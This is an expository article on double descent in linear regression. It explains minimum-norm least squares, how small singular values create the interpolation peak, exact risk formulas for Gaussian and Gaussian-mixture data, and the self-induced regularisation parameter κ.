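# Double descent in high-dimensional linear regression, for single-Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture data

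## The regression problem and the double-descent curve

Double descent is a pattern in which a statistical model's test error, its error on fresh examples, falls as parameters are added, climbs to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Textbook statistics explains the first fall and the climb as a trade-off between models too simple to capture the pattern in the data and models flexible enough to fit the noise. The second fall attracted wide attention only in the late 2010s, when large neural networks that fit their training data perfectly turned out to predict well. Linear regression shows the same behavior and is simple enough that mathematicians can calculate the whole curve.

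### Fitting a linear model

The data are n training pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is a list of p numbers, the features, and each y is a single number to predict. In a medical study x might hold the activity of p genes in one patient, and y that patient's blood pressure. The linear model supposes that

y = xᵀβ + ε,

where β is an unknown vector of p coefficients, xᵀβ is the sum of the features weighted by those coefficients, and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The squared length r² = ‖β‖² measures how strong the signal is. Stacking the inputs as rows gives the n × p data matrix X, and with the responses and the noise stacked the same way the whole training set becomes y = Xβ + ε.

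Least squares picks the coefficients b that minimise ‖y − Xb‖². If p is below n and no feature is a combination of the others, exactly one b does this. If p exceeds n there are more unknowns than equations, and (for full-rank data) infinitely many choices of b reproduce every training response exactly, noise included. The usual way to choose among them is minimum-norm least squares, the least-squares solution with the smallest Euclidean length. One formula covers both cases:

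β̂ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy.

The ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix along the directions where it is non-zero and leaves the others at zero.

Suppose we have one training example with two features, x = (1, 2), and y = 5. Any b with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fits it perfectly, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). The shortest such b is (1, 2), so it is the minimum-norm solution, and it points in the same direction as x. In general, β̂ lies in the row space of X, the set of all linear combinations of the training inputs.

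Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖². Its solution tends to β̂ as λ goes to zero, which is why many papers call β̂ the "ridgeless" estimator. Gradient descent on the squared error also reaches β̂ if it starts from zero and takes small enough steps. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. Each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb), which is a combination of the training inputs, so the iterates stay in the row space, which contains only one least-squares solution. The standard training method and starting point therefore produce the shortest solution without an explicit penalty.

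### Measuring the error

The interpolation threshold is the model size at which training error first reaches zero. For ordinary least squares with full-rank data it is

p = n,

since n equations in n unknowns have an exact solution. Other models have other thresholds, and for neural networks the threshold also depends on how long training runs.

Excess risk is the expected squared test error minus the part that no predictor could remove, σ². For a new input x₀ from the same distribution,

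R = E[(x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ)²].

It splits into two parts once the training inputs X are held fixed and only the noise varies. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the inputs (mean zero for now), Σ̂ = XᵀX/n for its estimate from the sample, and Π = I − Σ̂⁺Σ̂ for the projection onto the directions orthogonal to every training input. The bias is the error from signal in those directions, about which the training data carry no information:

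B = βᵀΠΣΠβ.

The variance is the error from training noise that the fit has absorbed into the coefficients:

V = (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂⁺Σ),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Then R = B + V. In the small example, let the true β be (5, 0), the noise zero and Σ the identity. The fit returns (1, 2) and loses (4, −2), the part of β at right angles to x. The bias is the squared length of that part, 20 out of a signal strength of 25. Noise of variance σ² would add a variance of σ²/5, the 5 being the squared length of x. When p is at most n and X has full rank there are no unexplored directions, and the bias is zero.

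Papers differ in how they split the risk into bias and variance. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) averages over the training inputs as well as the noise, which moves part of the lost signal from the bias to the variance without changing the total risk.

For any finite n and p the risk depends on which inputs happened to turn up. The proportional limit removes that randomness by letting both numbers grow together,

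n → ∞, p → ∞, p/n → γ,

with γ a fixed positive number. Here the risk settles on a definite value that depends on γ. Classical statistics instead fixes p and sends n to infinity, which pushes the variance to zero and the threshold out of view. The limit is a good guide at moderate sizes: Nakkiran ran 50 simulated trials at each sample size with 1,000 features and found close agreement with the limiting formulas.

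### The three stretches of the curve

The shape is easiest to follow in numbers. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, study a response that depends on 100 independent standard Gaussian features, of which the analyst uses only p. The rest act as extra noise. There are 40 training examples, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. Their exact formula gives these test errors (noise included) when features enter in random order, and when they enter with the most useful first, in a version where the squared coefficients shrink like 1/j²:

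| Features used (p) | Random order | Most useful first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.13 |
| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite | infinite |
| 42 | 25.4 | 2.03 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When p is below n, each added feature reduces the unexplained signal but adds variance. If the best features are added first, the reduction outweighs the added variance at first but not later, so the error follows the textbook U-shaped curve, with a minimum of about 0.12 near p = 14. If the features are added in random order, each explains on average a hundredth of the signal, which is too little to offset the variance it adds, so the error rises from the first feature on and there is no "first descent".

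Near n, the error becomes very large because the smallest singular values of X approach zero and the fit amplifies noise along the corresponding directions. The infinite entries are averages over training sets, and any single fit has a finite, though often enormous, error.

Above n, the training error stays at zero while the test error falls again. With more features to spread the coefficients over, the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly gets shorter, and less noise ends up in the predictions. In the random-order column, the test error falls below its lowest value before the peak, and the best model uses all 100 features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu show that this happens whenever r²/σ² exceeds a cutoff, which is about 1.7 for these sizes. The actual ratio is 25. With the best features first, the model with 14 features has a much lower test error than the model with all 100, and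 the error has started to rise again by the end of the column. Double descent therefore doesn't guarantee that a larger model is better. Zhao (2026) makes the same point in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, noting that the curve depends on the noise, the signal strength, the features, the optimiser and the regularisation.

### When more data raises the error

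The peak depends on the ratio of p to n, so it can be crossed by changing either one. Model-wise double descent is the curve against p with n fixed, as in the table, and sample-wise double descent is the curve against n with p fixed. If n starts well below p, collecting more data moves the problem along the second curve towards the threshold.

Nakkiran's example has 1,000 features, r = 1 and σ = 0.1. His limiting formulas show the excess risk rising from about 0.19 with 900 examples to about 1.0 with 990, diverging at 1,000, and falling to about 0.1 by 1,100. As n approaches p, each new example lets the estimator capture the signal along one more direction, which steadily reduces the error from missing signal, but the noise term grows without bound. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) extends this result beyond the average over many training sets.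 It derives how the risk itself fluctuates and compares confidence intervals at different sample sizes to confirm, under certain assumptions, that the larger sample does worse.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found a counterpart in neural networks. For some sizes of a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, training on 18,000 German–English sentence pairs gave worse translations than training on 4,000. The larger dataset lowered the error curve overall but also moved its peak towards bigger models, so models near the new peak did worse. They also found a third version, epoch-wise double descent, in which the test error of one large network falls, rises and falls again during training.

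### History

Double descent was observed about thirty years before it was named. In 1983 Leo Breiman and David Freedman computed the exact risk for Gaussian inputs, but only for p up to n, so their result stops at the peak. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the full shape to a 1989 experiment by Vallet and co-workers, who trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and plotted error against n. Opper and co-workers supplied the first theory in 1990, and Robert Duin published curves against the number of features, on real data, in 2000. None of this work reached mainstream machine learning. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues introduced the name in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018, journal version 2019). Using 10,000 images of handwritten digits, they found a peak at 10,000 random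 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability, and similar curves for small neural networks and random forests. They suggested that earlier statisticians had overlooked the pattern because they usually worked with small fixed sets of features or with regularisation, which flattens the peak. Within months, Hastie and colleagues and the first version of the paper by Belkin, Hsu and Xu gave the exact linear theory. In 2025 *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* noted that studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent, perhaps because of regularisation and early stopping. The theory is now rigorous for linear models, but Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still describe a complete account for deep networks as elusive.

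### One Gaussian or several

Most of the exact theory concerns single-Gaussian data, or something close to it. In the single-Gaussian case, every input comes independently from N(0, Σ), so the points form one cluster centred at zero, and Σ describes its spread in each direction. Real datasets often contain several clusters, such as patients from different hospitals or images of different objects. A Gaussian mixture is the simplest model of such data. Each input x belongs to cluster k with probability πₖ and is drawn from that cluster's Gaussian, N(μₖ, Σₖ).

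If all clusters share the same β, the formulas for bias and variance stay the same, except that the second-moment matrix M = E[xxᵀ], the weighted average of Σₖ + μₖμₖᵀ over the clusters, replaces Σ. The distribution of the random matrix X also changes, and with it that of Σ̂. In the setting of Hastie and colleagues, x is a fixed linear transformation of p independent random numbers. A mixture violates that assumption because one draw of the cluster affects all p features at once. Whether the mixture has the same limiting error as a single Gaussian with second-moment matrix M therefore has to be determined case by case. When some suitably chosen single Gaussian does give the same error, this is called Gaussian universality.

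Clusters can differ in four ways, separately or together:

- **Mean.** The clouds have the same shape and different centres μₖ. An intercept in the regression can absorb one overall mean, but it cannot absorb the differences between the centres.
- **Covariance.** The clouds share a centre and differ in shape, so a direction in which one cluster varies widely may be nearly flat in another. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, give the example of real gene-expression measurements pooled with synthetic ones from a generative model. Synthetic data can vary in far fewer directions than the real data, and their pooled set produced two peaks instead of one.
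- **Regression coefficients.** The response follows y = xᵀβₖ + ε, with a different βₖ in each cluster, as when a drug helps one group of patients and harms another. No single coefficient vector is right for everyone, so a single linear rule generally keeps some excess risk however much data it gets.
- **Label.** The response is the cluster's identity, for instance y = +1 for one cluster and −1 for the other. There is no β in the data and no added noise. Least squares fits the ±1 values as if they were ordinary numbers, the sign of the prediction names the cluster, and the natural measure of error is the share of new points that land on the wrong side.

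## How small singular values create the peak

Least squares estimates a coefficient by dividing the change in the responses by the change in the inputs. If the training inputs barely vary in some direction, the divisor is close to zero, so a little noise in the responses produces a very large coefficient. The singular value decomposition makes this precise, and a single cluster centred at zero is enough to show the effect.

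### Noise divided by singular values

Every n × p matrix X is a sum of simple pieces,

X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + sₘuₘvₘᵀ.

Each vⱼ is a unit vector of p numbers that gives a direction in feature space. Each uⱼ is a unit vector of n numbers, one per training example. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The singular value sⱼ is positive and measures how much the training inputs vary along vⱼ; its square is the sum of the squared projections of the n inputs onto vⱼ. If the data have full rank, there are m = min(n, p) pieces.

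The pseudoinverse replaces each sⱼ by 1/sⱼ, so the minimum-norm fit is

β̂ = Σⱼ (1/sⱼ)(uⱼᵀy) vⱼ.

Now substitute y = Xβ + ε. The signal contributes sⱼ(vⱼᵀβ) to uⱼᵀy, and the noise contributes uⱼᵀε. Dividing by sⱼ cancels the factor on the signal, but the noise never had such a factor:

β̂ = Σⱼ (vⱼᵀβ) vⱼ + Σⱼ (uⱼᵀε/sⱼ) vⱼ.

The first sum is the part of β in the row space of X, which the fit recovers exactly however small the singular values are. The second sum contains only noise, which the fit divides by sⱼ along each direction vⱼ.

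For a new input x₀ the prediction error is therefore

x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ = Σⱼ (1/sⱼ)(x₀ᵀvⱼ)(uⱼᵀε) − x₀ᵀΠβ.

The last term is the signal in directions orthogonal to every training input, and it vanishes for full-rank data when p is at most n. In the sum, the noise components uⱼᵀε are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², because the u's are perpendicular and have length 1. Squaring the sum and averaging over the noise and over x₀ gives the variance,

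V = σ² Σⱼ (vⱼᵀΣvⱼ)/sⱼ².

When the inputs are isotropic (Σ = I, equal spread in every direction) each numerator is 1, and

V = σ² (1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + … + 1/sₘ²).

One very small singular value can add more to the variance than all the others combined. In the earlier example with one training input, (1, 2), the only singular value is √5 and the variance is σ²/5. Adding a second input, (1, 2.1), which points in almost the same direction, gives singular values of about 3.2 and 0.031 and raises the variance to about 1,041σ². If the true β is (5, 0), both responses should be 5, but recording the second as 5.1 moves the fit from (5, 0) to (3, 1). Adding a third input, (2, −1), lowers the variance to about 0.3σ², so with two features the error peaks at two examples.

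Those two inputs were nearly parallel by design, but random inputs in high dimensions produce a weak direction almost automatically when p is close to n.

### Why the weak direction appears near p = n

The eigenvalues of the sample covariance Σ̂ are the numbers sⱼ²/n, plus zeros when p exceeds n. With isotropic inputs, fixed p and unlimited data they would all equal 1. In the proportional limit they don't. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, gives their spread: the non-zero eigenvalues fill the interval from

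(1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)².

The lower edge is 0.086 at γ = 0.5 and 0.0026 at γ = 0.9. It reaches zero at γ = 1 and then rises again, to 0.0024 at γ = 1.1, 0.17 at γ = 2 and 4.7 at γ = 10. Zero eigenvalues add bias but not variance, since the pseudoinverse leaves them at zero. Only directions with small but nonzero eigenvalues amplify noise. For isotropic inputs these appear at one ratio of p to n, and Huang and colleagues attribute the single peak to this.

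*Double Descent Demystified*, an ICLR Blogposts tutorial by Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors, gives a geometric explanation for why the smallest nonzero singular value dips when the number of training inputs reaches the number of features, p. Each new input partly repeats directions that earlier inputs have already covered, and only the remainder is new. For isotropic Gaussian inputs with p = 100, the first input has an average squared length of 100. The part of the 50th input perpendicular to the first 49 has an average squared length of 51, and the part of the 100th perpendicular to the first 99 has an average squared length of 1. Only one input therefore measures the last direction in feature space, and its component in that direction is so short that the measurement is unreliable. Inputs after the 100th add variation in every direction, including the weak one, so the smallest singular value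 rises again.

Adding features with n fixed has a similar effect once p exceeds n. Each extra feature gives every training input another independent coordinate, so the inputs get longer and closer to orthogonal. All n singular values grow, roughly like √p once p is much larger than n, so the fit divides the noise by larger numbers.

The Marchenko–Pastur edge describes the limit and is zero at p = n, so it doesn't show how small the smallest singular value is at finite sizes. *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2008) proves that for a matrix with a rows and b columns (a ≥ b), the smallest singular value is with high probability at least of the order of √a − √(b−1). This expression is about 3 for a 100 × 50 matrix. For a 100 × 100 matrix it is about 0.05, the same order as 1/√100 = 0.1, while the largest singular value is near 20. A singular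 value of 0.1 contributes 100σ² to the variance on its own. The theorem covers any independent entries with mean zero, unit variance and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, including entries that are +1 or −1, so this scale isn't specific to Gaussian data.

### The exact variance for Gaussian inputs

For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the expected sum of the 1/sⱼ² has an exact formula at finite n and p. Below the threshold, the sum is the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹. This matrix has an inverse-Wishart distribution, and its mean is the identity matrix divided by n − p − 1, so the expected sum is p/(n − p − 1). Above the threshold, the same calculation for the n × n matrix XXᵀ gives n/(p − n − 1).

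The odd-looking "−1" has a simple origin. An identity in Tao and Vu's *Random matrices* (2008) rewrites the sum of inverse squared singular values in terms of distances. For p ≥ n,

Σⱼ 1/sⱼ² = Σᵢ 1/dᵢ²,

where dᵢ is the distance from training input xᵢ to the span of all the other training inputs. To see why distances matter, suppose the response to xᵢ contains an error εᵢ. The fit must reproduce that error without disturbing its predictions on the other n − 1 examples. The shortest way to do so is to move the coefficients along the part of xᵢ that is perpendicular to all the others. This part has length dᵢ, so the coefficients have to move by |εᵢ|/dᵢ. An example that is nearly a combination of the others has a tiny dᵢ, and its noise does enormous damage.

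For Gaussian inputs, the perpendicular part of xᵢ is a standard Gaussian vector in k = p − n + 1 dimensions, so its squared length dᵢ² follows the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. If k is at least 3, the average of 1/dᵢ² is 1/(k − 2), and summing over the n rows gives n/(p − n − 1). If k is 1 or 2, the average is infinite because the chi-squared distribution has too much probability near zero. When p is below n, the same argument applies to the p columns of X, whose squared perpendicular lengths each have n − p + 1 degrees of freedom.

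That leaves the bias above the threshold. An isotropic Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle, so the row space of X is a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space. On average it contains a share n/p of the squared length of β, whichever way β points, and the fit misses the rest. Altogether, averaged over training sets,

V = σ² p/(n − p − 1) and B = 0, for p ≤ n − 2;

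V = σ² n/(p − n − 1) and B = r²(1 − n/p), for p ≥ n + 2.

At p = n − 1, n and n + 1 the mean variance is infinite. Breiman and Freedman's 1983 calculation covered the lower range, and Belkin and colleagues added the upper one. With n = 100 the formulas give:

| Features (p) | Lower edge (1 − √γ)² | Variance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.086 | 1.02σ² | 0 |
| 90 | 0.0026 | 10σ² | 0 |
| 98 | 0.0001 | 98σ² | 0 |
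| 99 to 101 | about 0 | infinite | at most 0.01r² |
| 110 | 0.0024 | 11.1σ² | 0.09r² |
| 200 | 0.17 | 1.01σ² | 0.50r² |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 0.11σ² | 0.90r² |

The variance rises slowly at first, then sharply as p approaches 100. It grows tenfold between 50 and 90 features, and almost tenfold again over the next eight. Past p = 100, the average of dᵢ² is 11 at p = 110, 101 at p = 200 and 901 at p = 1,000, and the variance falls accordingly. At p = 1,000 it is about 0.11σ², the same as at p = 10. This is partly because the larger model fails to learn much of the signal, since 100 examples can reveal only a tenth of a signal spread over 1,000 equally important directions.

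Belkin and colleagues also prove that results from a single training set are usually close to these averages when n is large, though the guarantee weakens as p/n approaches 1. Below the threshold, the variance formula holds for any invertible covariance Σ, because stretching the features changes Σ and Σ̂ in ways that cancel. Above it, the variance depends on the shape of Σ. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the divergence stays at p = n for correlated features, which need not be Gaussian. The condition concerns the dependence that remains after the features are rescaled to unit covariance.

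### Three conditions for a peak

Nothing in the formula for the prediction error needed ε to be random. In the original paper version of the tutorial, *Double Descent Demystified* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues replace it by e, the residuals of the best possible linear model: whatever that model leaves unexplained in the training responses, for any reason. The part of the prediction error that can blow up is then

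Σⱼ (1/sⱼ)(x₀ᵀvⱼ)(uⱼᵀe).

Each term is a product of three factors, so it is large enough to cause a peak only when the singular value sⱼ is small, the test input x₀ has a sizeable component along the matching direction vⱼ, and the residuals have a sizeable component along uⱼ.

They tested this on synthetic data, with responses generated by a known rule, and on three public datasets: California Housing (house prices), Diabetes (disease progression in patients) and WHO Life Expectancy (figures by country). In linear regression the number of parameters equals the number of features, so they varied the number of training examples instead of the number of parameters. On all four datasets, the test error of ordinary least squares spiked sharply at n = p, and on the real datasets the smallest non-zero singular value was lowest near the same point. They then removed one factor at a time.

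They set every singular value below a cutoff to zero before fitting, and repeated this for a range of cutoffs. The spike shrank or vanished. The fit has no component along the deleted directions, so noise along them cannot affect it, and with a cutoff c no remaining term in the variance can exceed σ²/c² (for isotropic inputs). The fit also loses any signal along those directions. Principal component regression works this way, keeping only the directions in which the inputs vary most. Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024), in *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, analyse it for inputs with a spiked covariance, in which a few directions vary much more than the rest, and find that it prevents the interpolation peak. A ridge penalty also limits the division by small singular values, without deleting any directions.

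Schaeffer and colleagues projected each test input onto the leading singular directions before predicting. Again the spike shrank or vanished. The coefficients were as wrong as before along the weak directions, but the projected inputs had no component there, so those errors did not affect the predictions.

The same effect occurs without that artificial projection when the test inputs are the training inputs themselves, with fresh noise in the responses, which statisticians call a fixed design. The component of training input xᵢ along vⱼ is sⱼ times the i-th entry of uⱼ, so sⱼ cancels the factor 1/sⱼ and no amplification remains. The variance averaged over the training inputs is σ²p/n up to the threshold and σ² from there on. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) compares the two kinds of test input in a regression with n = 100, σ = 0.5 and 50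 relevant features. The error on new inputs peaks at the threshold and then falls again. The error on the training inputs with fresh noise follows a U shape and then stays flat at 2σ² = 0.5, as it must for any model that reproduces its training responses exactly. Curth argues that double descent went unnoticed for so long partly because the statisticians who developed the textbook account mostly had fixed designs in mind.

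To remove the residuals, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a linear model to the entire dataset, replaced every response with that model's prediction, and ran the experiment again. The relationship was now exactly linear, and the spike disappeared. At n = p there are as many equations as unknowns, and without residuals their solution is β, however small the singular values are.

A curved relationship or a missing feature produces residuals, just as noise does. Missing features account for most of the peak in the random-order example of Belkin and colleagues, which has 40 training examples and 100 relevant features. The test error at p = 42 was 25.4, and setting the noise to zero in their formula lowers it only to 23.8. This is because the 58 omitted features act as noise with variance 0.58, compared with 0.04 for the real noise.

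The sum over singular directions is an algebraic identity, so the results of the ablations were almost guaranteed, but they do show that ordinary datasets meet all three conditions. An analyst can cut off small singular values in practice because this changes the estimator, whereas the other two ablations change the data. The tutorial on ICLR Blogposts also reports the reverse experiment, in which shifting the training residuals towards the uⱼ of the smallest singular values raised the test error by one to three orders of magnitude and left the training error unchanged.

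Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reached a similar explanation by studying how to reconstruct a map of sea surface temperature from a few sensors. They describe each weekly map, with 44,219 ocean points, as a weighted combination of 100 fixed spatial patterns. Estimating the weights is a regression with 100 unknowns and one equation per sensor, so the threshold is at 100 sensors. They ran all 16 combinations of four choices: sensors in chosen or random places, readings with or without noise, full maps or maps simplified to the 100 patterns, and least squares with or without regularisation. Regularisation always suppressed the spike. Without it, a spike needed both a contaminating signal (noise, or finer patterns outside the 100) and a set of sensors that amplified it, which usually occurred near 100 sensors and sometimes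 at fewer. These two conditions are enough here because an error in any of the 100 weights shows up in the reconstructed map, so the condition on test inputs always holds. Engineers often use exactly as many sensors as patterns, which Klishin and colleagues identify as the worst possible choice. They got lower errors from fewer sensors with regularisation.

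## The exact risk for single-Gaussian data

The finite-sample formulas for isotropic Gaussian inputs get simpler as n and p grow together. The variance factor p/(n − p − 1) tends to γ/(1 − γ), its counterpart n/(p − n − 1) tends to 1/(γ − 1), and n/p, the share of β that the training inputs reveal, tends to 1/γ. In the proportional limit the excess risk of minimum-norm least squares is therefore

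R = σ² γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

R = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Hastie and colleagues prove this limit without assuming Gaussian inputs. Above the threshold, they assume the p features are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, unit variance and a finite moment of some order above four. The noise must be independent of the inputs, and the length of β must stay at r as p grows, but β can point in any direction. Below the threshold, four finite moments are enough, and the inputs may also have any covariance whose eigenvalues stay above some fixed positive number. The result therefore covers features that are equally likely to be +1 or −1, but not features with very heavy tails. The convergence is almost sure, so it applies to the risk for a single training set as well as the average over many.

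Sometimes the features don't even need to be independent. Hastie and colleagues pass d independent Gaussian numbers through a neural network layer with random weights and use the p outputs as features. When d is much smaller than p, these features contain far less randomness than p independent numbers. Yet if the activation function has no constant or linear part on Gaussian inputs (a shifted and rescaled |t| is an example), the limiting variance is the same as for independent features, and so is the bias averaged over all directions of β. This is a case of Gaussian universality.

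The limiting risk describes a typical training set, but not how often the risk is much larger. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) bounds this probability for independent features with a smooth enough distribution. At fixed n and p, the probability that the risk exceeds its bias by more than x falls off like x to the power −(|p − n| + 1)/2. With 10 examples and 12 features the power is −1.5, so the risk has a finite mean and an infinite variance. In the proportional limit, the probability of exceeding the limiting risk by any fixed amount shrinks like exp(−½|1 − γ| n log n), whereas with a ridge penalty it shrinks at least as fast as exp(−cn²) for some constant c. A single eigenvalue close to zero is enough to make the risk large. Choosing a different interpolating solution can't make this much rarer, because every linear rule that fits the training data exactly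 also fits the noise. In practice, the danger is mostly at small sizes or near the threshold, since −½|1 − γ| n log n is already about −230 for n = 100 and γ = 2.

### When the second descent helps

A natural baseline is to always predict zero, which has excess risk r². Whether the risk falls below this baseline after the peak depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S = r²/σ². Below the threshold, least squares beats the baseline when γ is less than S/(S + 1). Above the threshold, minimum-norm least squares beats it only if S exceeds 1 and γ exceeds S/(S − 1).

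To find the best point above the threshold, set the derivative of the risk to zero. The bias rises at rate r²/γ² and the variance falls at rate σ²/(γ − 1)², and the two balance at

γ = √S/(√S − 1).

At the minimum, the excess risk is σ²(2√S − 1), which is σ²(√S − 1)² below the baseline. When S is 1 or less, the variance falls faster than the bias rises, so there is no minimum. The risk decreases towards r² without reaching it, so predicting zero is better than any fit above the threshold.

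| S | Best γ above the threshold | Excess risk there | Excess risk of predicting zero | γ below the threshold with the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.41 | 1.83σ² | 2σ² | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.81 | 3.47σ² | 5σ² | 0.78 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 9σ² | 25σ² | 0.90 |

The table is easiest to use with p fixed. With 1,000 features and S = 5, the risk reaches a local minimum of 3.47σ² at about 553 examples, rises to its peak at 1,000, and doesn't fall back to 3.47σ² until about 1,288. More than doubling the dataset from 553 to 1,200 examples therefore increases the risk.

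With n fixed, the risk is lowest at γ = 0, where it is zero. This is because the formula assumes that the p features in the model carry the whole signal, however few they are. A small model therefore misses no signal and has very little variance, while a large one has the same total signal spread over more coefficients. Under this assumption, having many parameters can never be best overall. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, objects that such a curve compares a different regression problem at every p, and so isn't really a double-descent curve. An analyst deciding whether to add features has one fixed problem, in which the features outside the model still affect the response.

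### Features left out of the model

Hastie and colleagues add those features back. Let r² be the strength of the whole signal and u the share of it that belongs to features outside the model. If all features are independent with unit variance, the omitted ones look exactly like extra noise of variance r²u to the fit, and they also add r²u to the error of every prediction. The limiting excess risk becomes

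R = r²u + (σ² + r²u) γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

R = r²u + r²(1 − u)(1 − 1/γ) + (σ² + r²u)/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Now a larger model has a smaller u, and where the risk is lowest depends on how quickly u falls. Hastie and colleagues study u = (1 + γ)^(−a), where a larger a means that the early features carry more of the signal. They show that for S above 1 and a at most 1 + 1/S, the risk is lowest past the threshold. With S = 5 and a = 1, every model below the threshold does worse than predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 5σ². The best model has γ ≈ 5.3 and does only slightly better, with an excess risk of 4.62σ². With S = 5 and a = 5, the best model is below the threshold, at γ ≈ 0.4, and has an excess risk of about 2.2σ², against 3.5σ² for the best one past the threshold. Whenever S is above 1, the risk eventually rises again as the missed signal grows towards r².

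When features enter in random order from a finite pool of P relevant ones, as in the example of Belkin and colleagues, the risk only rises before the peak. The cutoff for S above which the full model wins therefore comes from comparing it with no model at all. The full model has excess risk r²(1 − n/P) + σ²n/(P − n − 1), and using no features costs r². The full model is better when

S > P/(P − n − 1).

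Belkin and colleagues call features weak when each one matters a little and nobody knows beforehand which matter most. With such features and P much larger than n, a signal slightly stronger than the noise is enough for the risk to be lowest when the regression uses all P features.

Their paper also studies a noiseless model with non-Gaussian inputs. The features are waves of different frequencies on a circle, and the training inputs are random points on that circle. The risk again blows up near p = n and then decreases. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) analyses random Fourier matrices of this type at finite sizes and includes the dependence on the noise variance.

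### Unequal variances and the number κ

Real features rarely have equal variances. When Σ isn't the identity, the minimum-norm fit learns high-variance directions better than low-variance ones, and the risk above the threshold depends on the direction of β. Calculating this risk requires two tools from random matrix theory.

The Stieltjes transform condenses the eigenvalues a₁, …, aₙ of a symmetric matrix into a single function,

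m(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1/(aᵢ − z).

The Stieltjes transform of a matrix with eigenvalues aᵢ is the average of 1/(aᵢ − z) as a function of z, and it determines all the eigenvalues. At z = −λ, with λ > 0, it equals the average of 1/(aᵢ + λ), the kind of sum that appears in the risk of ridge regression with penalty λ. As λ goes to zero, it approaches the average of 1/aᵢ, which causes the double-descent peak.

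The deterministic equivalent replaces a random matrix with a fixed one that yields the same results in the limit. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, explain why this can work. A random vector with n independent entries of unit variance is about √n away from its mean, so for large n it is not close to any fixed vector. But the average of its entries is within about 1/√n of a fixed number. Similarly, a large random matrix stays random, but many single numbers computed from it, including the risk, approach fixed values. To find the limit of such a number, one only needs a fixed matrix that yields the same limit.

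Bach sketches how to combine the two tools for a ridge fit with penalty λ. Let m be the Stieltjes transform of the n × n matrix XXᵀ/n.

1. The fit's error on training example i equals the error it would make on that example if it had never seen it, divided by 1 + qᵢ. Here qᵢ measures how strongly example i pulls the fit towards itself.
2. The average of 1/(1 + qᵢ) over the training set is exactly λm(−λ).
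3. Since xᵢ is independent of the other examples and has many coordinates, all the qᵢ are nearly equal to a common value, which is a trace involving Σ and the random matrix (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹.
4. Replacing that random matrix by its deterministic equivalent gives an equation with one unknown, κ = 1/m(−λ).

Write λ₁, …, λₚ for the eigenvalues of Σ (λ without a subscript is still the penalty). The equation is

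λ = κ (1 − (1/n) Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ)).

Now let the penalty go to zero. If p is below n, the sum can never reach n, so κ goes to zero as well. If p exceeds n, κ stays positive and the bracket has to vanish:

n = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ).

The j-th term of this sum lies between 0 and 1 and is the fraction of the coefficient along eigenvector j that the minimum-norm fit recovers on average. The fractions add up to n because n examples can determine n numbers. The fit recovers most of the coefficient along directions with variance far above κ and little of it along directions with variance far below κ. κ therefore acts as a ridge penalty even though the fit has no explicit one, which Bach calls self-induced regularisation.

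The risk follows from κ. Let bⱼ be the component of β along eigenvector j, and let D be the sum of the squared fractions, D = Σⱼ (λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ))². Then

V ≈ σ² D/(n − D),

B ≈ n/(n − D) · κ² Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ²/(λⱼ + κ)².

Adding the noise in the test response makes the structure clearer:

test error ≈ (σ² + κ² Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ²/(λⱼ + κ)²)/(1 − D/n).

The sum in the numerator is the signal that the shrunken coefficients miss. It is added to the noise, and dividing by the denominator inflates both by the same factor. In the isotropic case every λⱼ is 1, so κ = γ − 1 and D = n/γ, and the two formulas reduce to σ²/(γ − 1) and r²(1 − 1/γ).

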